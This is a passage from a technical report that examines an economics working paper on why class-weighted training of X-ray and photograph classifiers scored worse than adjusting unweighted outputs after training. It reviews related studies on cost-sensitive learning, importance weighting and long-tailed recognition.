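The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics research organisation, released Autor and colleagues' study as a working paper in November 2025. According to the paper's notice, the bureau circulates such papers for comment without peer review. In August 2026, a project page at MIT still listed the study as a working paper.

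### The earlier study with two classes

Three of the four economists had already compared losses on the X-rays in 2022, in a paper they revised in 2024. Caplin and colleagues used all 112,120 images and only two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia. They gave pneumonia a weight of 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99 and the other class the remainder, for ratios of about 2.3, 9 and 99 to 1. For each weight, they trained 480 networks on different splits of the data. They then averaged each image's outputs from the 96 networks that had it in their test sets.

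They converted the outputs of each group of networks to suit each of the three losses, and scored every group on every loss:

| Loss used for scoring | Trained with 0.7 | Trained with 0.9 | Trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.7 | 0.03750 | 0.03752 | 0.03762 |
| Weight 0.9 | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
| Weight 0.99 | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

The networks trained with the mildest weight had the lowest loss in all three rows. The fixed-set picture predicts that the lowest loss in each row would belong to the networks trained with that row's weight. Caplin and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that no group does better on another group's loss than that group does (p = 0.0014, corrected for multiple comparisons).

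The differences are tiny, however. On the 99-to-1 loss, the networks trained with the weight of 0.7 did about 0.4% better than those trained on that loss itself. According to the paper's introduction, weights closer to equal are better for almost any reasonable objective because the network learns more. The table supports the direction of that claim, but an improvement of 0.4% would be hard to notice in a hospital.

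The comparison also has no networks trained with equal weights, so it only compares heavy weights with light ones. The companion study of calibration by Caplin and colleagues included equal weights but did not compare the weighted losses.

Autor and colleagues describe the earlier effects as statistically significant but economically small. They suggest that the gap grew to 6.96% in the new experiments because choosing among many classes is a harder problem than choosing between two. That may be right, but the two studies differ in several other ways:

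| | Two-class study | 2025 X-ray experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia images in the data | about 1,400 | about 270 |
| Predictions scored | averages over 96 networks | single networks |
| When training stopped | when the validation loss stopped improving | after 40 epochs, with the best epoch picked on the test images |
| Lightest weighting compared | about 2.3 to 1 | none |

Averaging could account for much of the difference. If heavy weights make single networks more erratic, averaging 96 of them would hide most of that effect. The scarcity of pneumonia images could also matter. Because the two studies differ in these other ways, comparing them can't test the economists' explanation. That would take an experiment that changed only the number of classes.

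### Nine business data sets

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues had already run a larger comparison in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (2022). They found that the rule used to make decisions generally affected costs more than the loss used in training did. Their nine public data sets covered fraud detection, direct marketing, credit scoring and customers who cancel a service, and ranged in size from 7,032 customers to 590,540 transactions. The rarer outcome made up between 0.16% and 27% of cases.

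The costs differed from case to case. In the fraud data, an investigation cost a fixed amount of 10, and a missed fraud cost the full value of the transaction. Vanderschueren and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a neural network with one hidden layer, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They trained each kind on three losses:

- plain cross-entropy;
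- weighted cross-entropy, with each example weighted by what an error on it would cost;
- expected cost, which treats the model's output as the probability of taking action (such as starting an investigation) and averages the resulting costs.

They then tried nine rules for turning outputs into decisions, including the ordinary cut-off of 0.5 and a threshold calculated from each case's own costs, as in Elkan's example of card payments. They measured savings, the share of costs a model avoids compared with giving every case whichever single answer is cheaper overall. Perfect decisions would score 1. The table shows averages over the nine data sets.

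| Classifier and training loss | Cut-off of 0.5 | Threshold from each case's costs | Best of the nine rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, plain | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Logistic regression, weighted | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Logistic regression, expected cost | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Neural network, plain | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Neural network, weighted | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Neural network, expected cost | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
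| Gradient boosting, plain | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Gradient boosting, weighted | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gradient boosting, expected cost | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The largest differences come from mismatches between the training loss and the decision rule. Using a cut-off of 0.5 with a plain model leaves the costs out entirely, and the neural network's savings drop from 0.41 to 0.12. Using the cost-based threshold with a weighted model applies the costs twice, once in the model's inflated outputs and again in the threshold, and its savings drop from 0.40 to 0.13.

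With suitable rules, the differences between the losses are much smaller. The plain neural network saves 0.41 and the weighted one 0.40. For gradient boosting, the plain version leads more clearly, saving 0.41 against 0.37 for weighted cross-entropy and 0.39 for expected cost. For logistic regression, expected cost does better, saving 0.38 against 0.36 for plain cross-entropy. That agrees with Vinciotti and Hand's argument that training on costs can help a model too simple to represent the true probabilities, although a difference of 0.02 in an average over nine data sets is weak support.

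Other results in the comparison are poor evidence for training on the costs because of how the researchers scored the models. When they ranked the models by average expected cost, those trained on costs came out ahead, but the ranking used the plain models' outputs without adjustment, as with the X-ray networks. It also penalises accurate probabilities. If a patient's risk is 0.05 and a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, an output of 0.05 has an expected cost of 4.75 and an output of 1 has an expected cost of 0.95. The second output describes the patient's risk less accurately but scores better, because the measure treats an output of 0.05 as flagging the patient only one time in twenty.

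Measures of ranking avoid this problem. On AUROC and average precision, a similar measure that focuses on the rarer class, the three plain models had the best average ranks. Only their lead over the worst model, logistic regression trained on expected cost, was statistically significant. Since these measures ignore the costs, they can't show whether a model is better on the expensive cases. Among cases of the rarer class, the models trained on costs tended to give higher outputs to the more expensive ones. A plain model doesn't need to do this, because the threshold can account for each case's cost afterwards.

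Vanderschueren and colleagues did not convert the plain models' outputs and score them on the weighted loss, so they did not test whether training on a loss can make a model worse at that loss. Autor and colleagues believe their study was the first to show that it can. The two studies agree fairly well on the cost of decisions. With flexible models, adjustment after training did about as well as weighted training or somewhat better, and the gains were usually small.

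## The argument that cost weights reduce the reward for learning

Autor and colleagues explain their results with a theory from the economics of incentives. They argue that cost weights correctly shift a classifier's outputs towards the costly class, but also reduce its reward for learning which patients are ill. "Incentive" and "reward" are shorthand here and don't imply that a network wants anything. The reward for learning something is the resulting fall in the network's training loss.

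### Learning and choosing

*Roy Models* (2026), Autor's lecture for MIT students, introduces the theory through Chan, Gentzkow and Yu's study of 3,199 radiologists. One radiologist may diagnose pneumonia more often than another because she worries more about missing it, or because she is worse at telling who has it. The radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more cases. If the radiologists had differed only in how much they worried, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer, so they must also have differed in skill.

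Autor and colleagues make a similar distinction for classifiers. A classifier learns how probable each class is for a given image, then uses those probabilities to choose an output. Theorem 1 gives the best choice for any set of probabilities, but does not show how good the probabilities will be.

The economists call this an "as if" description, because a network may never calculate an undistorted probability on the way from pixels to output. They therefore define what a network has learned using only its outputs and the true classes. Take all the patients who receive the same output P, and let Q be the share of them who have pneumonia. Q is what the network has learned about those patients. Their Proposition 1, the learning identity, is

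average loss = average of the expected loss of output P when the true probability is Q

Suppose a weighted network outputs 0.84 for 1,000 patients, and 50 of them have pneumonia, so P is 0.84 and Q is 0.05. Their total loss is 50 times the loss for an ill patient plus 950 times the loss for a healthy one, which equals 1,000 times the expected loss of outputting 0.84 when the true probability is 0.05. The proof for any number of classes works the same way, by averaging first within each group and then across groups.

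The identity lets us compare networks that were trained differently. An unweighted network that outputs 0.05 for the same 1,000 patients has learned exactly as much about them as the weighted one. However, Q leaves out any information that is in a network's inner layers but not in its output. The economists also define Q for an unlimited supply of test cases, whereas gradient descent works with a limited set of training images.

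### The loss that remains

Now suppose the network always chooses the best output for the probability q that it has learned. With two classes, that output is p = w1·q / (w1·q + w0·(1−q)), and the remaining loss is

R(q) = −[w1·q·log p + w0·(1−q)·log(1−p)]

R is positive when q is between 0 and 1, and zero when q is 0 or 1, because the network is then certain and right. Since the output is already the best one, only further learning can reduce the average of R.

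Proposition 2 gives the slope of R. For any fixed output, the expected loss is a straight line in q. R is the lowest of all these lines at each q, so its graph is concave, like an arch. At each point it touches only the line for the best output, and has the same slope as that line. For two classes the slope is

R′(q) = −w1·log p + w0·log(1−p)

With more classes, each class y has one term, −w_y·log p_y, which is the weighted loss on an image of that class at the best output.

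The weight multiplies the logarithm in this term, but it also raises p, which brings the logarithm closer to zero. At q = 0.5 with equal weights of 0.5, the pneumonia term is 0.5 × 0.693, or 0.35. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the best output is 0.99 and the term is 0.99 × 0.010, or 0.01. The weight has almost doubled, but the term is about 35 times smaller.

With these weights, the best output is 0.92 for a patient whose probability of pneumonia is 0.1, 0.99 for one at 0.5 and 0.999 for one at 0.9. Even a modest suspicion of pneumonia therefore puts the best output close to 1, whatever else the X-ray shows. Autor and colleagues conclude that the network gains little from learning more about such patients.

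In the limit where all the weight is on pneumonia cases, the network can reach a loss of zero by outputting 1 for every patient, so learning from the X-rays cannot reduce its loss. But someone with these costs doesn't mind false alarms, so they should flag every patient whatever the X-rays show. The X-rays are of no use to the human either, so this limit doesn't show that cost weights remove the reward for learning something the human would find useful.

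### Internal and external alignment

The economists use two definitions to describe how human and machine can be misaligned. A loss achieves internal alignment if training on it produces the model that does best on that loss. It achieves external alignment if training on it produces a model that, combined with a decision rule, gives the human the highest expected utility.

Nobody knows what the best possible model would score, so the economists compare weighted training with adjustment after training on two measures, the weighted loss and decision utility. These tests can reveal a failure but can't prove alignment, because a weighted model that beats the adjusted one might still do worse than a third. A loss can fail only one of the two tests, as it did for enlarged hearts, where adjustment lowered the weighted loss but did not improve the average decision.

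Autor and colleagues also borrow the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They use "inner" for choosing outputs and "outer" for learning probabilities, so these terms do not correspond to internal and external alignment.

### Slope and curvature

The economists base much of their argument on the slope of R, which they describe as the marginal incentive to learn. This report's own calculation, given below, suggests that the reward for learning depends on the curvature of R, which is how quickly the slope changes.

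If a network knows only the base rate b, its remaining loss is R(b). After it has learned to distinguish patients, its remaining loss is the average of R(Q), so

reward for learning = R(b) − average of R(Q)

Economists who study payments to forecasters measure incentives the same way. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) defines the incentive to acquire information as the gain from reporting with the information rather than without it.

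The average of Q stays the same however much a network learns. If 3 in 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the learned probabilities must average 0.003. Suppose an engineer added 5 to the loss for every pneumonia patient, whatever the output. R would become steeper by 5 everywhere and the average loss would rise by 0.015, but no amount of learning could reduce that increase. The slope of R therefore doesn't create a reward for learning by itself.

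Patients at q = 0.5 show how misleading the slope can be. With equal weights, the slope there is zero, yet learning to separate these patients into halves at 0.3 and 0.7 lowers the loss by 0.041. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the slope is −0.036, but the same learning lowers the loss by only 0.0017.

For a small separation, into halves at q − d and q + d, the reward is about half the size of the curvature times d². Differentiating the slope gives the curvature:

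R″(q) = −w1·w0 / [q·(1−q)·(w1·q + w0·(1−q))]

Equal weights of 0.5 give −1/[2·q·(1−q)]. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the reward under weighted training relative to unweighted training, for weights that add up to 1:

relative reward = 2·w1·w0 / (w1·q + w0·(1−q))

The table gives this ratio for weights of 99 to 1 and 6.7 to 1. The second set of weights comes from Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, who estimated that the average radiologist in their study considered a miss 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

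| Probability of pneumonia | Relative reward, 99 to 1 | Relative reward, 6.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The relative reward is exactly 1 at the decision threshold, which is 0.01 for the heavier weights and 0.13 for the milder ones. It is lower above the threshold and rises to almost 2 far below it. In the framework of Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, class weights multiply cross-entropy's emphasis on each threshold by the relative reward, apart from a factor of two that comes from comparing with weights of 0.5.

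The reward for learning to separate patients also depends on how far apart their probabilities are. If a network learns to separate them by a fixed small difference in raw score, the reward is greatest at a probability of 0.5 under equal weights and at 0.09 under weights of 99 to 1. On the log-odds scale, the peak moves exactly halfway from 0.5 to the decision threshold. Weighting therefore shifts the reward towards the threshold and reduces it for patients well above the threshold.

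This is roughly what the doctor would want, since she flags patients at both 0.3 and 0.7. It is also why weighted training selected the more useful feature in the two-feature clinic.

Autor and colleagues are right that weighting reduces the reward in the middle of the range. Between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the slope changes by 2.2 with equal weights but by only 0.13 with weights of 99 to 1, so the weighted curve has little curvature there. They also concede that weighting raises the marginal incentive at extreme probabilities, so weighted training might work best where early learning is very easy.

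This concession matters more when the incentive is measured by the curvature. Weighting gives the higher incentive only to patients with probabilities below about 0.0001 when measured by the slope, but the threshold rises to 0.01 when measured by the curvature. With a base rate of 0.003, at least 70% of patients must be below that higher threshold, because otherwise the learned probabilities would average more than 0.003.

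A network that starts from the base rate can therefore gain more from its first small steps under weighted training. Splitting a group of patients with a rate of 0.003 into halves with rates of 0.001 and 0.005 lowers the loss by 0.00057 with the weights and 0.00036 without them. But weighting reduces the total reward for learning to identify every patient perfectly from 0.0102 to 0.0070.

### The size of the weights

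These comparisons depend on the size of the weights as well as their ratio. Autor and colleagues make the two weights add up to 1 in their theory. In their experiments, they instead scale the weights to give both methods the same starting loss. In a two-class task with a base rate of 0.003, this would change the weights from 0.99 and 0.01 to 1.17 and 0.012, compared with 1 and 1 in unweighted training. An engineer might also use 99 and 1 without any scaling. The relative rewards would then be:

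| Probability of pneumonia | Equal starting loss (1.17 and 0.012) | No scaling (99 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.90 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

Weighting reduces the reward at all four probabilities when the starting losses are equal, but increases it at all four without scaling. In both columns, the relative reward is about 39 times as high at a probability of 0.003 as at 0.5.

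The economists say that making all the weights larger would not restore the incentive to learn. Engineers would have to reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and this would cancel the increase. The X-ray networks used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the slopes and so cancels most of the increase automatically.

But if increasing every reward by the same factor doesn't make a network learn more, reducing every reward by the same factor shouldn't make it learn less, so any harm has to come from the uneven pattern of rewards. Autor and colleagues seem to accept this when they interpret their analysis as showing "distortions" in the surface that gradient descent follows. Their broader claim that weighting weakens the incentive to learn is harder to defend, because whether the overall reward rises or falls depends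 on the scale of the weights.

### Paying people to gather information

For human experts, the overall size of the reward does matter. A scoring rule pays forecasters according to their stated probabilities and what then happens, and it can be proper in the same sense as a loss. For example, paying a constant minus the cross-entropy makes a risk-neutral forecaster honest, but does not guarantee that she will investigate.

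If investigating has a fixed cost, she will investigate when she expects it to raise her payment by more than that cost. Doubling the payments doubles the expected gain but not the cost, so a large enough payment can make almost any useful investigation worthwhile.

Autor and colleagues connect their theory to research on paying people for whom learning takes effort, including a 2019 working paper by Nicolas Lambert. They also cite *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025), which considers a company that wants to forecast demand for an unfamiliar product. Before asking consumers what they would pay for the product, the company has them bet on the average answer. A proper scoring rule determines the payment for the bet, and the company can increase that payment until consumers find it worth learning about the product.

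The shape of the scoring rule also affects how well it rewards effort. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) studies which rule gives the strongest incentive when the person paying doesn't know exactly what information the forecaster could obtain. A teacher has this problem if she wants all her students to grade assignments carefully but the students differ in what they can find out. The logarithmic rule (which corresponds to cross-entropy) and the quadratic rule (squared error) are each best in different situations.

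The comparison between a radiologist and a network fails when rewards are scaled up. An employer can pay a radiologist more to study an X-ray for longer, but the economists themselves argue that multiplying a network's loss by a constant has no such effect. Rewards can affect how much a network learns only if something in training corresponds to the radiologist's effort.

### Whether the theory predicts the result

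Weaker rewards alone cannot make weighted training worse on its own loss. In the fixed-set picture, weighted training still finds the model with the lowest weighted loss, however small that model's advantage over the others.

The theory therefore depends on an obstacle to learning. In his lecture, Autor says that incentives matter because "frictions" prevent the network from learning perfectly. For the theory to work, the friction has to make good models harder to reach under the weighted loss. A network that is merely too small to represent the true probabilities doesn't meet this condition, because it has the same limit under every loss and weighted training could still find the best model within that limit.

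Caplin and colleagues had rejected the fixed-set picture for their two-class X-ray networks, but they could not reject a version in which a network behaves as if learning has a cost. For example, the networks trained with a pneumonia weight of 0.7 did better than those trained with 0.99, by 0.00012 on the 0.7 loss and by 0.00005 on the 0.99 loss. If the extra learning had a cost of 0.0001, it would be worth acquiring under the 0.7 loss but not under the 0.99 loss.

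They call these pseudo-costs because the costs may not correspond to computing time or any other real resource. One possible source is code that uses the loss to decide when to stop training. Caplin and colleagues published their study in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2025, with the same conclusion that the networks behave as though learning were costly.

The researchers report that, on the estimated losses, the test would have failed if the three groups of networks had been paired with the three losses in any other order. The test still gives the argument only modest support. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data to gauge the effect of chance, only 53% of the samples satisfied the condition exactly. They also inferred the costs from the same results the costs are supposed to explain.

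The weights in that study added up to 1, so raising the pneumonia weight from 0.7 to 0.99 reduced the weight on healthy patients from 0.3 to 0.01. Since almost all the patients were healthy, this also reduced the total loss. A fixed cost of learning would matter more relative to a smaller loss, even if the pattern of rewards had stayed the same. The 2025 experiments gave both methods the same starting loss, and weighted training still did worse, so the smaller loss alone is unlikely to explain the problem.

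The result Autor and colleagues found is consistent with their theory but doesn't follow from it. Their propositions describe the rewards, but not which patterns in an X-ray are easy to learn or how a smaller reward affects gradient descent. If learning to separate patients with a probability of 0.3 from those with 0.7 also helps a network separate 0.002 from 0.02, reducing the reward for the first task could make decisions near the threshold worse. If the two tasks require different features, shifting the reward toward the second could improve those decisions.

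The four diseases allow a rough check of this argument. If weighting does harm by reducing the reward for a network's first steps away from the base rate, it should do the most harm on the most common disease. The table uses the two-class formula with weights that add up to 1.

| Disease | Base rate | Relative reward at the base rate | Reduction in weighted loss from adjustment after training |
|---|---|---|---|
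| Pneumonia | 0.003 | 1.5 | 6.96% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.012 | 0.91 | 4.49% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.024 | 0.59 | 6.22% |
| Infiltration | 0.105 | 0.18 | 1.40% |

The results are roughly the opposite of what this argument predicts. Weighted training was furthest behind for pneumonia, where this reward is highest, and closest for infiltration, where it is lowest. This is a crude check, because the networks had to distinguish many classes and most of their learning may have happened far from the base rate. But it is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which weighted networks learn less because the reward for their first steps is too small.

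## Other explanations for the loss in performance

Besides changing the reward for learning, cost weights make a few images count far more than the rest, and their effect on a network can change as training continues. So the result Autor and colleagues found could have other causes: noise from uneven weights, weights that lose their effect, damage to what the network learns about images, or poor calibration. Some of these overlap, and several could contribute at once.

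### Noise from uneven weights

If a few examples carry most of the weight in an average, the average is less reliable than an ordinary one. Survey statisticians measure the loss of reliability with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If ten images have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 10, their effective sample size is 20²/110, or about 3.6. The weighted average of the eleven images is therefore about as reliable as an ordinary average of three or four.

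With a base rate of 0.003 and weights of 99 to 1, the effective sample size is 5.5% of the full training set, or about 3,500 X-rays instead of roughly 64,000. If this reduction explained why weighted training did worse, weighted training should have done worst where the effective sample was smallest.

| Class with extra weight | Effective share of the data | Reduction in weighted loss from adjustment | Reduction in absolute terms |
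|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 4.0% | 4.49% | 0.018 |
| Maple tree | 4.0% | 15.4% | 0.029 |
| Collapsed lung | 4.8% | 6.22% | 0.023 |
| Pneumonia | 5.5% | 6.96% | 0.056 |
| Cat | 11.9% | 27.3% | 0.009 |
| Infiltration | 12.4% | 1.40% | 0.003 |

The percentage reductions don't follow the prediction. Cats have one of the largest effective samples but by far the largest percentage reduction. The absolute reductions fit somewhat better, since the two largest effective samples have the two smallest reductions. Among the other four, though, pneumonia has the largest effective sample and also the largest reduction.

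The formula also overstates the noise that class weights add. If a network gives the same output to every patient in a group, the output that minimizes the weighted loss converts back to exactly the share of the group who have pneumonia, so the weights don't reduce precision.

Precision suffers only when a model has to combine evidence from patients with different risks. In logistic regression, class weights have the same effect on precision as giving each patient the weight

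g = w1·w0 / (w1·q + w0·(1−q))

where q is the patient's true probability. If 0.4% of patients have a risk of 0.5 and the rest have a risk of 0.001, the base rate is again 0.003. Suppose the model has to estimate a single constant that raises or lowers everybody's log odds. Each patient's label then carries information in proportion to q·(1−q), and in large samples the effective share of the data is

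(sum of q·(1−q)·g)² / [(sum of q·(1−q)) × (sum of q·(1−q)·g²)]

This comes to 52%, not 5.5%. The example uses a logistic regression rather than a deep network, but it shows that the simple formula can be wrong by a factor of nine.

Noise can also enter through the training steps. The X-ray networks trained on batches of 16 images, and only about one batch in 21 contains a pneumonia image. That image usually carries 87% of its batch's weight, so weighted training takes about twenty steps without a pneumonia case and then one that depends mostly on a single patient. By comparison, infiltration appears in 83% of batches, collapsed lung in 32% and enlarged heart in 18%.

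This version of the noise explanation ranks the four diseases almost correctly, with only enlarged heart and collapsed lung in the wrong order. It fits the photograph results less well, because weighted training still did worse there even with batches of 512, which contain about 51 cats or 5 maple trees on average.

### The Gauss–Markov explanation

Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation based on the Gauss–Markov theorem. In linear regression, if the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, ordinary least squares gives the most precise estimates of any linear unbiased method, so weighting the observations unevenly can only make the estimates less precise.

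The economists reply that this explanation would predict that unweighted training does better even without adjustment, which it did not for pneumonia.

This reply is weak because the theorem compares two estimates of the same quantity, whereas class weights change the quantity that a classifier estimates. Unadjusted outputs therefore score badly on the weighted loss, however precise they are. Comparing precision requires converting the outputs first, as the economists recognise in their appendix.

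A better reason to doubt that the theorem applies is that the errors do not have equal variance. The variance of a yes-or-no label is q·(1−q), which is 0.25 for a patient whose q is 0.5 and about 0.003 for one whose q is 0.003. But a similar result holds for cross-entropy. Minimising it without weights is maximum likelihood estimation, which in large samples is the most precise standard method if the model can represent the true probabilities. The economists' objection therefore does not rule out the noise explanation, although the gains they measured support it only in some cases.

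If the gap comes from noise, more training data should reduce it, and so should averaging many networks trained on different samples. The two-class study by Caplin and colleagues averaged many networks and found a tiny gap, which is consistent with this explanation, but the study differed in too many other ways to test it.

### Weights that fade during training

Once a large network classifies all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy just by scaling up its raw scores. When an image's score is well on the correct side of the cut-off, its loss is roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin, the distance between the score and the cut-off. Multiplying this loss by 99 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 99, or about 4.6. That is a large change if the margins are around 5 and a negligible one if they are around 100.

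In a simple case with one image from each class and a single feature, the best boundary is the midpoint between the two images if the weights are equal. Weights of 99 to 1 move it by 2.3/s, where s is the size of the parameter that multiplies the feature. As training increases s, the boundary moves back toward the midpoint.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) looked for this fading in practical networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other, and trained for 1,000 epochs from nine random starting points.

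Early in training, the importance weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label. Networks with the same importance weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine starting points for each weighting before calculating the first figure, which tends to raise it. Even so, the importance weights seem to have affected the labels no more than the random starting points did.

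The effect of the weights fades slowly. The two researchers also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Flipping 5% of the training labels in the cat and dog experiment did not stop the effect from fading, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

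Two common techniques, L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) and batch normalisation (which rescales the numbers passing between layers), preserved some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. Byrd and Lipton find the L2 result awkward for engineers, because the strength of an unrelated penalty then determines how much the costs affect the model.

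Removing images of one class had a lasting effect, but weighting the loss did not. Resampling and weighting have different effects on a network that can fit all its training data, though they may be equivalent in theory.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) works out the theory for linear models. If a straight boundary can separate the training examples, the weights on those examples affect only how fast gradient descent approaches its final boundary, not which boundary it approaches. Larger weights on the examples closest to the boundary can speed this up, but convergence is still very slow, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. If no straight boundary can separate the examples, the weights change where the final boundary falls among the overlapping examples.

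Fading could produce the result in the X-ray experiments. If the weights in the loss stopped having an effect, the weighted network's outputs would drift towards those of an unadjusted, unweighted network, whose weighted loss is much higher. Adjusting an unweighted network's outputs after training would then give a lower weighted loss than training with weights, even if both networks had learned equally well.

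For pneumonia, the evidence is mostly against the idea that the weights lost their effect during training. The weighted networks did much better than the unadjusted ones, so the weights still had an effect. Weighted training also reached its lowest average loss within ten epochs, and the X-ray networks used batch normalisation. Partial fading is harder to rule out for the photographs. Autor and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, as Byrd and Lipton did with BERT, and it classified most pictures almost perfectly. They do not report its unadjusted scores.

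### When weights still work

In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) studied last-layer retraining, a case between these extremes. Engineers refit only the final layer of a trained network, often on a small new data set. The outcome depends on δ, the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of examples. When δ is close to zero, the usual inverse-frequency weights work. When δ is above 1, the layer can separate the examples and weights have no effect. In between, weights work but have to be larger than usual.

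The researchers derive the right size for squared error and two bell-shaped classes, with the aim of making the error rates of the two classes equal. If the rare class has a share π of the data and r = (1−π)/π is the usual ratio of weights, the corrected ratio is

r + (r − 1)·δ/(2π − δ)

For a rare class with a 20% share, the usual ratio is 4. The formula gives a ratio of 5 when δ is 0.1, 7 when it is 0.2 and 13 when it is 0.3. The ratio becomes infinite at 0.4, and above 0.4 no weight can equalise the errors.

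Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on photographs of celebrities, 21% of whom had straight hair, and on CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and aeroplanes. Most of the last layer's inputs carried little information, so the researchers counted only the dimensions that captured 99% of the variation, three for the celebrities and two for the vehicles. With 20 celebrity photographs, the formula raises the ratio from the usual 3.8 to 5.3, and the larger weight gave a much lower error rate on the class the network handled worse. With 1,000 photographs, the usual ratio was still not the best, although the formula barely changes it at that size.

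The limit is strict for rare diseases. At a base rate of 0.003, δ has to stay below 0.006, so with 64,000 X-rays the last layer could have no more than about 380 informative inputs. This is only an illustration, because the X-ray networks did not meet the formula's assumptions and the economists trained every layer. But it suggests that a weight can be too weak to do what was intended long before its effect disappears.

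### Damage to the learned features

The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers, called its learned features, and the last layer turns these into class scores. Adjustments after training can't restore information missing from the features.

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, asked whether rebalancing helps a network by improving its features or by moving the boundaries between classes. Their main data set, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. They tested on equal numbers of images from every class. Natural sampling draws each training image with equal probability, while balanced sampling draws each class with equal probability.

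The table gives the percentage of test images that a 50-layer network classified correctly. Common classes have more than 100 training images and rare ones fewer than 20.

| Training | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sampling throughout | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Balanced sampling throughout | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Natural, then balanced for the whole network | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
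| Natural, then balanced for the last layer only | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Retraining only the last layer with balanced sampling worked best. Retraining the earlier layers as well lowered overall accuracy by 3.2 points. Using a learning rate ten times smaller for this made the drop smaller, with accuracy at 48.8%. The best method that trained all the layers together, moving gradually from natural to balanced sampling, reached 47.2%.

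One variant needed no retraining. Training with natural sampling tends to make the last layer's parameters larger for common classes, which gives those classes an advantage. Kang and colleagues divided each class's parameters by a power of their overall size and reached 49.4% accuracy. The same correction raised accuracy from 65.8% to 69.3% on iNaturalist, a collection of 8,142 species, and from 30.2% to 37.9% on a collection of places. This correction closely resembles adjusting the probabilities after training, but it changes the parameters instead.

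The researchers also retrained last layers on features learned with each kind of sampling. Features from natural sampling gave the best overall accuracy. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) calls this surprising, because engineers had assumed that learning good features for rare classes required balanced data.

*Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) credits two earlier works with showing that rebalancing or re-weighting a whole network harms its features. The experiments in the table did not test re-weighting, because they changed how often images appeared and not the loss. Their result may not carry over to re-weighting, since Byrd and Lipton found that resampling and weighting can have different effects. The experiments also aimed for equal accuracy on every class, which does not reflect a judgment about costs.

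In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) compared features from networks trained with a weighted loss, with resampling, or with neither. They took the features at the point in training where engineers usually lower the learning rate, and tested them by training new linear classifiers on them with a large balanced data set. The features learned with weights or resampling were worse than those learned with neither.

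Some researchers suspect that heavy weights make early training unstable, so they recommend delayed weighting. The network first trains on the unweighted loss, and the engineer adds inverse-frequency weights once the learning rate has dropped. The steps are then small, so the weights cannot move the parameters far from the values the network has already learned.

They combined this schedule with a loss that sets each class's margin in inverse proportion to the fourth root of its size, so a class with 16 images needs a margin five times as large as one with 10,000. On iNaturalist, training with this loss reached 64.6% accuracy without weights and 68.0% with delayed weights, according to figures that Kang and colleagues copied from the paper but could not reproduce. The difference shows a benefit from adding weights late, but showing that adding them early does harm would also require a result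 for the same loss with weights from the start.

If weighting damages features, that would explain the X-ray result, because adjustment after training starts from better features. This explanation is compatible with the theory of incentives, which offers one reason why features might suffer. Another possible reason is unstable training steps, which would do the most harm when the weighted class rarely appears in a batch. The X-ray results don't directly support either reason, because Autor and colleagues did not test the networks' features separately.

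### Calibration or information

The economists converted the unweighted networks' outputs with the cost formula but scored the weighted networks' outputs without converting them. A weighted network could have learned as much about the patients and still scored worse because its outputs were too high or too low for the weighted loss.

Their learning identity provides a way to check, because it allows the loss to be split in two. With P for the output, Q for the true share of pneumonia and R for the remaining loss, as before,

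average weighted loss = average of R(Q) + average of [expected loss of P at Q − R(Q)]

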